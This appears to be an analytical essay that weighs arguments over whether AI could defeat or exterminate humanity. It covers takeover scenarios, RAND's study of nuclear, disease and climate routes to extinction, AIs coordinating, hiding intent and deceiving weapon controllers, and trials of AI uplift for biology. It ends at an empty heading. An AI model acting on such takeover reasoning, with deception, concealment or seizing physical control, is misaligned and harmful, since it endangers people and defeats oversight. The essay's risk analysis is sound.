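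The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view by looking at politics. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, he writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists should be running the world, which they aren't. Patel thinks political leaders are powerful mainly because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Current training makes AI better at valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks has little to do with this kind of power, though he allows that an AI could in principle acquire a politician's skills and drives.

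Patel's dilemma exposes a weak point in the argument from superior intelligence. If intelligence means success in achieving goals, the more intelligent side wins almost by definition, but it is doubtful that developers are building intelligence in that sense. They are plainly building skill at research and reasoning, but if that is what intelligence means, we need a further reason to think it would win a war.

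*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, borrows from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size could mean height, weight or volume, and a long thin snake is hard to rank against a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger than either. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The comparison answers the objection that "superintelligence" is meaningless. It is less effective against Patel's argument, because a jet's size doesn't determine who controls it.

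The two sides also disagree about how far AI could surpass human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far better than people at chess, where speed of calculation decides the game. In many other fields, they argue, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already near the limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction doesn't cover every kind of persuasion, so a system could do very well on some existing tests and still be unable to persuade a guard to open a gate. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and that others asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

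The AI Futures Project agrees that chance sets a limit but sees no reason why it should lie at the human level. In 1980, political pundits would have looked like the best possible forecasters. Researchers then identified superforecasters who did better, and teams of superforecasters with software did better still. The group concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields. I think the AI Futures Project has the stronger argument on the principle, since nothing in evolution would have pushed people to the highest possible skill at either task. But a higher limit shows only that better persuasion is possible, not that some form of words would make a whole population surrender.

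Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom AI would help. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they hope to prevent capable systems from gaining power, so that people assisted by AI would be a match for any AI. Karnofsky supposes that the AIs people would turn to for help have turned against them, in which case human power might fall sharply just when people needed it. Patel's emphasis on cooperation gives Karnofsky some support. If countries became powerful because large numbers of capable people worked together, then millions of AIs that cooperate well are more worrying than one brilliant machine.

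### How quickly an AI could invent things

A plan to overpower humanity might require technology that doesn't exist yet, and developing new technology usually requires experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have improved through a similar cycle of practice over more than two decades. The cars have taken longer because mistakes on a real road are dangerous, and each stage has to be safe enough to allow the next. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect new knowledge about medicine or economic policy to come slowly, because societies won't allow unlimited experiments on people.

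The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours of driving. Self-driving cars were slow to develop because they needed far more data than a person does, and future systems may need less. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, so a system that learned efficiently could discover a lot about people without formal experiments.

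This reply addresses the number of trials but not how long each one takes. A better learner might need ten experiments where a human team needs a thousand, but if a material has to age for a year to show whether it cracks, the learner must still wait or find another way to predict the result. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would have practically no bounds, pointing out that even a system with unlimited computing power would have to obey the laws of physics. An AI trying to overpower humanity wouldn't seek permission for its experiments, but it would have to hide the work or be able to defend it.

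Research on AI itself faces fewer of these delays because much of it happens on computers. The AI Futures Project therefore expects AI companies to adopt their own systems first and improve them quickly, without waiting for hospitals or courts. There are some early signs of this. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test called CORE-Bench, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. However, the test involves rerunning other people's code, which is a modest part of research. A better AI model would also still have to wait for factories to be built.

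This objection applies less to Karnofsky's argument, which doesn't require a revolutionary invention. The AIs he describes could win by accumulating money, equipment and allies of kinds that already exist. That would also take time, and people might notice. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

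### Software without hands

Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower humanity, though many people find it hard to see how a program could do so. He says AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for what they need. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if those people would frighten us, a large population of AIs without bodies should too.

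The comparison is meant to show that physical distance does not guarantee safety. But the people on the other planet would have their own food and power, and nobody on Earth could switch them off, whereas AIs run on machines that humans own. Karnofsky accepts that this would make the AIs' task harder, but he thinks a large population of them could probably still find somewhere to operate safely, perhaps with human help, and build up strength there. This is one of the least certain steps in his argument. He calls his account of it speculative, and it requires many AIs to prepare for a long time without revealing the plan.

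An AI that killed everyone would have to keep itself running. Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, discusses this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk. She calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain and expand its own population after a plague had killed every human. It would have to run power stations, repair robots, mine quartz, and turn the quartz into silicon and then into chips. Cotra says self-sufficiency seems necessary for AI to cause full human extinction.

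She thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His scepticism comes from writing about robots. Six years earlier he visited Starship, a company whose small delivery robots drove along pavements at four miles an hour and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Human hands have fine control and many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades while healing its own small injuries.

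Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI might quickly make them useful. She also mentions a stranger route, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

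Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings keep a particular machine working would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a generally intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories, where automation could be very profitable, than for the thousands of ordinary suppliers they depend on.

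Cotra and Lee disagree less about partial independence. Both can imagine an AI that makes all the important decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work it can't do. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that thousands of workers might be enough, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because places like a mine in Chile need workers on site.

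If Lee is right, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep tens of millions of people alive for a long time. That would protect humanity from extinction but not from defeat, because the AI could still enslave the workers it needed and kill billions of other people. The protection also depends on the AI caring about its own future, since a system that didn't would not need a working chip industry once people were gone. RAND has studied the separate question of whether such a system could physically kill everyone.

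### Rival AIs

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, they might keep one another in check. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new technology, but he doesn't think such a balance would help if AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans, however many companies the AIs belonged to.

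His reply assumes that AIs from different developers would side with one another. Copies of a single model might do so easily. But a system built by a Chinese company and one built by an American company might have quite different aims, and neither would have an obvious reason to prefer the other to humans. If two AIs both want control of the same resources, they are rivals, and one could gain by warning people about the other. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could communicate by ordinary means such as email, but they would still need some way to trust each other to keep an agreement.

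The balance could also fail if one developer reached human-level AI well before the rest, because it could have millions of copies at work before a rival had any. A balance between rival AIs also does not prevent wars. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power between states and make a conflict between great powers more likely. A war in which both sides used AI could kill enormous numbers of people, even if neither side's AI disobeyed an order. Rival AIs are therefore a good reason to doubt that one system could defeat everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect few deaths.

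### Whether the capability alone is a reason to worry

Karnofsky argues that anyone who believes AI could defeat humanity should already be worried about misaligned AI, even before hearing why an AI might develop goals of its own. Very few things, he reasons, could end civilisation if they "tried". Civilisation has lasted for thousands of years and survived two world wars, which suggests that most dangers are not large enough to end it. If people are about to create something that could, Karnofsky thinks they should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous.

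He says in a footnote that the inference assumes developers could, within this century, build AI able to do most of what humans do to advance science and technology. Someone who thought such AI was 500 years away could accept that it would be able to defeat humanity and still have more urgent worries.

Another assumption lies in the word "tried". In Karnofsky's main scenario, AIs work throughout the economy, possibly operating robots and weapons, and all coordinate against humans. This scenario presupposes a great deal of access and a shared intent, so a reader can agree that humanity would lose in it and still think that combination very unlikely. Karnofsky also thinks a small number of AIs could be dangerous if they acquired enough computing power.

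If all the world's farmers stopped supplying food to everyone else and defended their stores, they could starve billions of people. Hardly anyone fears this, because farmers have many different aims, need customers, care about people who don't farm, and have never tried anything like it.

Karnofsky's inference therefore needs the further premise that we lack equally good reasons for confidence about AI. This is quite plausible, because human-level AI has no history, its developers might not understand its aims, and copies of one model could coordinate much more easily than farmers could. With that premise, he can soundly conclude that the burden of proof is on those who build such a system to show why it would be safe, but not that disaster is likely.

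How worried to be also depends on how one treats a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance that AI kills all eight billion people were 0.1%, the expected number of deaths would be eight million, which would justify a serious effort at prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such percentages rest on neither a base rate nor a precise model. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

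The AI Futures Project replies that being very uncertain about a danger doesn't justify acting as if we were certain of safety. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some commentators correctly expected COVID-19 to become a pandemic based on its growth curve, while others considered this too speculative because it required several unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project admits that it could have chosen a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The asteroid may be a more useful comparison for Karnofsky's inference, because astronomers took a 2% chance of impact seriously enough to keep measuring without first deciding that the asteroid would hit.

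## Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI could defeat humanity in Karnofsky's sense by locking people up, but some people who warn about AI expect it to kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares describes the outcome he thinks most likely as "literally everyone on the planet dying". An AI that killed all but a few thousand of the world's 8.3 billion people might still not end the species.

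In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. They found that this would be extremely difficult, but they did not find that it was impossible.

### The hypothesis

Michael Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a project he proposed. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out in detail how an AI might kill everyone.

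The RAND researchers chose three dangers commonly regarded as threats to human existence: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each one, they considered how an AI might exploit it and what could prevent the AI from killing everyone. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer describes the work as analysis on paper, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the three cases simulations. The work is therefore evidence about weapons, disease and climate more than about the abilities of any existing AI.

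The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a merely plausible scenario would not be enough. If the team failed to refute it, that would mean only that they had found no certain route to extinction, and a likely one could still exist.

### Three verdicts

RAND is most confident in its conclusion about nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch every warhead held by the nine nuclear-armed countries, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. People are too numerous and too spread out for the weapons to hit them all directly. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

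The report, as quoted by The Sociable, found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. Some of those constraints are physical, and better AI would not change them, but others are institutional. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) says RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI got into those systems without permission. The judgement that AI can't start a nuclear war is therefore much more likely to stop being true than the judgement that such a war would leave survivors.

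The researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, and they could not rule it out. Vermeer calls it a plausible threat. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to take further action to reach them. The deaths of so many workers would also almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI now depends on.

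Other scientists doubt that the earlier steps would go smoothly either. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that many things must go right, in the right order, for a biological design to work. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. This is a good reason to expect failures from today's methods, but a weaker one to expect them from a system much better at biology than any person. Even that system would probably have to test its designs.

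RAND concluded that ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. Deliberate manipulation of the climate on a vast scale, however, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Of the routes considered, this one has the strongest physical case for extinction, but AI's contribution to it is the hardest to identify. The researchers found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Somebody would have to run an enormous industrial programme while hiding its purpose from everyone who monitors such things.

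Press accounts have made these findings sound more reassuring than they are. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the researchers said extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but "thought they probably should be". In its published findings, though, RAND all but dismissed only one route to extinction. It left another undecided and accepted that a third could kill everyone if somebody carried it out. Vermeer's own answer to whether AI will one day kill us all is that "it is not absurd to say it could".

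### The last survivors

Much of RAND's doubt rests on simple arithmetic. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer writes could eventually revive the species. Each additional nine in the percentage would cut the number of survivors by a factor of ten, so a disease that killed 99.999% would leave about 80,000.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.3 billion |
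|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

The forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. To meet that threshold, an attack would have to leave alive fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

The chance of extinction depends on how many people a threat reaches as well as how deadly it is to them. If it killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a thousand, 8.3 million people would survive. Some people live on remote islands, work in polar research stations, or are at sea at any given moment. This is why RAND puts so much weight on isolated communities, and why a very high death rate in large cities would be weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

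The number of survivors may matter less than where they are. Suppose an event killed 99.99% of people at random. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and roughly nine in ten villages of a thousand people would have none. The 830,000 survivors would be scattered across the planet, many of them alone and without anyone who knew how to grow food. The same number of people living on islands that the disaster never reached would have a much better chance, because they would still have their families, tools and farms. "A few thousand" is therefore a reasonable minimum for a community that stays together, but it could be far too low for scattered individuals.

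RAND's report acknowledges that survival might only be temporary. A much smaller population without a working society would be less able to withstand a natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to rebuild. The researchers also concede that a capable enemy would probably combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill as many people. They assessed the three threats mainly one at a time, which makes each look less dangerous than it might be as part of a larger plan.

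The number of extra deaths from combining disasters depends on whether the same people escape each one. If two disasters each spared one person in 10,000, and escaping one was unrelated to escaping the other, only about 83 people in the world would survive both. If the same remote communities escaped both times, 830,000 would survive. Real cases would fall in between, since remoteness offers some protection against many dangers but not all.

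### Billions dead and billions left

Research on nuclear famine shows that a disaster could kill billions of people without coming close to causing human extinction. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) uses a climate model to estimate how much the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would be left. It calculates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Most of these deaths would be from hunger, many of them in countries that were not attacked.

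The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend heavily on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for years. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018) that most of the smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would never get that high, which would make the cooling much milder. The larger death tolls are therefore possible but uncertain.

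Even the worst of these estimates falls far short of extinction. If 5 billion people died, about 3.3 billion would remain, which is hundreds of thousands of times the number RAND thinks the species needs to survive. Xia and colleagues found that Australia and New Zealand would have more food than most countries, though they expected refugees to arrive there. Yet 5 billion deaths would be six times the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe and 100 million times the threshold in California's law.

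RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is therefore consistent with as many as billions of deaths. An AI would not need to invent anything to kill that many people, because the weapons already exist. It would need access to them, or influence over the people who have access. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, criticises RAND on this point. It notes that RAND's report treats as serious the risk that AI could lead to nuclear war by deceiving the people with authority over the weapons or by gaining unauthorised control of them. The Observatory finds it "hardly comforting" that the result would probably fall short of extinction.

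One reader replied under the post that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction and wasn't trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it is less helpful to people who take "AI probably couldn't kill everyone" to mean that AI couldn't kill most people.

### What an AI would need

From the three cases, RAND derived four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

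1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps by accident. His reasons are that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that can scheme and deceive. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

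Vermeer set out to ask only whether an AI could succeed, but the four "capabilities" in the study are not all capabilities. An objective is an intent. Control of physical systems is largely a matter of access, which depends on what people connect to an AI as well as on its skill at breaking in. Only persuasion and concealment are capabilities in the ordinary sense. Running without people requires both skill and access, because an AI that knew how to maintain a power station would still need machines to do the work.

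The list includes the objective of causing extinction because, in RAND's view, none of the three scenarios could lead to extinction by accident. A war or an epidemic can begin by mistake, but deaths would slow as survivors hid or adapted, and somebody would have to keep hunting them. An assessment of what an AI could do *if it tried* can assume the objective and examine only the other three requirements. Estimating how likely extinction is also means considering whether an AI would have that objective, because on RAND's account an AI with every ability on the list but no such aim would not kill everyone.

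Sienicki and Sienicki are less sure that an aim to kill is necessary, since an AI might do catastrophic harm while pursuing a different goal. Humans have wiped out many species this way, by hunting them for food or clearing the land where they lived. RAND's requirement that the AI aim to kill is convincing for a sudden attack on people who can still flee and fight back, but less convincing for a long period in which machines control the land, water and energy, because people could then die out from neglect.

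The requirement for physical control may become easier to meet as robots spread. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory considers robots less important, because an AI could hire or trick people. Human helpers might be enough for the early stages of an attack, but they would hardly be enough for the last, because the AI would still have to kill the helpers, and they might stop helping when they saw what was happening to everyone else.

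The ability to keep operating without people may be the most demanding item on RAND's list. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could maintain its own power stations and chip factories. RAND includes this ability because it found that a first attack would leave survivors, whom the AI would still have to kill after society collapsed. The requirement depends on that finding, because an AI that killed everyone at once would not need to survive for long afterwards.

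### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that RAND studied the wrong sequence of events. It argues that people who seize power show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless, and seldom begin by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants. The country then surrendered.

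According to this argument, an AI that had gained control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could make one part of the population kill another, or have a small group of people build weapons under a false pretext. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the argument says that the AI would have "billions of years" to carry out its plan. The calculations about survivors would then matter much less, because an isolated island that could protect people from a two-year epidemic would offer little protection from an enemy with time to search every island.

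The history of the Netherlands supports part of this argument more strongly than the Observatory's figure does. About 140,000 Jews lived in the country under German occupation, and the occupiers and their helpers murdered about 102,000 of them, nearly ninety times the number of people who died in the bombing. Control of the country gave the killers the means to murder on this scale, because they could use its population registers, police and railways.

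But the Allied armies ended the occupation after five years, and tens of thousands of Dutch Jews survived, many of them in hiding. The Observatory assumes that people who lost control to an AI would probably never regain it. That may be true if the AI is superintelligent, doesn't age and has no foreign enemies, but this example doesn't show it.

The 0.01% figure is also a poor guide to what it would take to subdue the world, which at that rate would mean killing about a million people today. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died, and the Dutch surrendered after five days of fighting a large army that was already in their country. They had a military command that could surrender for the whole country. Humanity has none, and some governments would keep fighting after others gave up. Most Dutch people could also expect to survive an occupation, whereas people who believed that an AI meant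 to kill them all would have no reason to surrender. The AI would therefore have to hide that intention, which is one of the things RAND said it would need.

The reply therefore moves some of RAND's obstacles earlier rather than removing them. To take power, an AI would still need access to physical systems, human help and secrecy. Karnofsky and his critics disagree about whether it could get them, and the Rotterdam comparison adds little to that dispute. An AI with lasting control over everyone could, almost by definition, kill everyone, at least once it no longer needed human labour. The argument therefore mainly needs to show that an AI could gain such control.

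### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. The researchers had to predict the plans of something far cleverer than they were. This is one reason the Observatory calls RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident".

This is a sound criticism of any claim to have proved humanity safe. Three researchers failed to find a way that was certain to kill everyone, but a more inventive planner might find one. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about their own method. Blocking one path to extinction lowers the risk from that path, but drawing conclusions about the overall risk requires looking at the alternatives.

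The possibility of an unknown method is not evidence that one exists. A reader of the Observatory's post objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for one example of a strategy that RAND had overlooked. Anyone who had thought of such a strategy would be right not to publish it, but if nobody can safely describe the method, outsiders can't tell whether the fear is well founded.

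Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning it must be possible to prove them wrong. Vermeer goes further and, according to the Los Angeles Times column, says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The column also quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a number no experiment could confirm.

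RAND's conclusions also depend on untestable assumptions about whether isolated communities would hold out long enough and whether a few thousand survivors would rebuild. The Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. It calls this an "inherently frustrating property" of the subject, since so much depends on whether a person finds a particular scenario plausible.

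Parts of the question are easier to examine than the whole. Any method would have to reach people on every continent and work before they noticed and responded, or despite their response. The AI would need machines or people to act for it physically. If anyone survived the initial attack, the AI would have to keep running until it had killed them too. Researchers can measure some of these things, such as how well a system deceives people or how long a power grid would run without staff. The results would apply to methods that nobody has described as well as to the three that RAND studied, but they could never rule out a method that avoided every obstacle.

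### The ceiling before and after a takeover

Another reader of the Observatory's post suggested asking people to estimate the most humans an AI could kill. The answer depends on whether humans can still resist.

As long as people can still respond, an attacker has to act faster than they do. Governments can close borders, guard weapons and cut the power to data centres, and families can leave the cities. The best evidence about this case comes from famine models and estimates of how many people would survive. It supports an upper limit of billions of deaths if an AI had access to the right weapons or to the people who control them. RAND's study suggests that causing extinction with a single attack would be very difficult, though not impossible.

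After a takeover, these defences would mostly be gone. The AI would already have met RAND's requirement for physical control, one of four, and would have much less need to hide. It would still need to be able to operate without people, and either to want to kill them or to remain indifferent to whether they lived. As long as it depended on human workers, it would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. If it could run its own mines, factories and power stations, the death toll could reach the whole of humanity.

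The higher ceiling applies only if an AI takes over, so it doesn't show that today's systems, or any system people can still switch off, could kill everyone. RAND's findings are about a sudden attack, and they don't show that people would survive under an AI that had already taken control. RAND and the Observatory are partly answering different questions, so it is consistent to accept that a single attack would leave survivors and that a permanent takeover might not.

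The difference also affects which precautions would help. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and tighter limits on the means of heating the planet. These would reduce the number of people an attack could kill, whether an AI, a government or a terrorist group launched it. They would help much less if people had lost control of their governments and armies. Vermeer also supports AI safety research, but he opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people care about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and thinks it irresponsible. The disagreement makes more sense if the Observatory is considering how many people an AI could kill after a takeover, when measures that make a disaster survivable would come too late.

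## What current systems have been measured to do

The arguments about takeover and extinction concern systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can test existing systems, and much of this work measures how well they can help with biological weapons, break into computers, and persuade people.

### Four kinds of evidence

The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used test of biology knowledge from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. These scores show that a model can answer well-written questions, but not that an untrained person would know what to ask or could carry out the answer by hand.

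In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, and other specialists may then grade what they produced. Red-teamers can follow up on surprises, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But the result depends on the graders' opinions, and these tests often lack a comparison group working without the model.

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with AI or with other resources, usually the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed. This is the most direct way to measure how much AI helps, but it is slow, so developers have often replaced the models by the time the results appear.

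The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated attack on a computer network, in which the model must complete 32 linked steps. Long sequences are difficult because errors accumulate. A model that completed each step 95% of the time, with no second tries, would finish all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. The simulation is simpler than a real attack, and a real network may have defenders who notice an intruder halfway through.

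### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do biology laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

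The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. They all had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

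The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

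Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, more than double it, or have an effect anywhere in between. For the three core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A factor of 1.32 would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 9%, and a factor of 2.35 would raise it to about 15%.

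The models' mistakes probably explain part of this. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent bad advice. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their analysis, more than a lack of hands-on knowledge held participants back.

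Over six weeks, participants in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### Why the result settles little

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because it was too small for the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

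Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The forecasters expected AI to more than double beginners' success rate, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group, and both figures were too high.

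The models are also several generations old. Participants mostly used systems released by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only in August. The weak help from the 2025 models doesn't show how much the 2026 models would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Beginners don't represent everyone who might misuse AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

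Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone.

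The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 suggests that physical work is the harder part, though the two studies used different tasks and people. Automation might narrow the gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on jobs that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In one real laboratory run, a robot successfully assembled DNA using instructions a model had written. A beginner's manual skill matters less if a robot does the handling, but the beginner would still need the robot, and one successful run is little evidence of how often this would work.

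The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, a small study by the AI company Reflection. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's model Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection cites the small sample and one significant outlier, and says it can conclude only that neither model offers novices material uplift. The study does not support even that conclusion, because the sample is small and contains an outlier, and because comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides. Reflection says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models. No laboratory result for novices using 2026 models appears to be public.

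### The case against alarm, and for precaution

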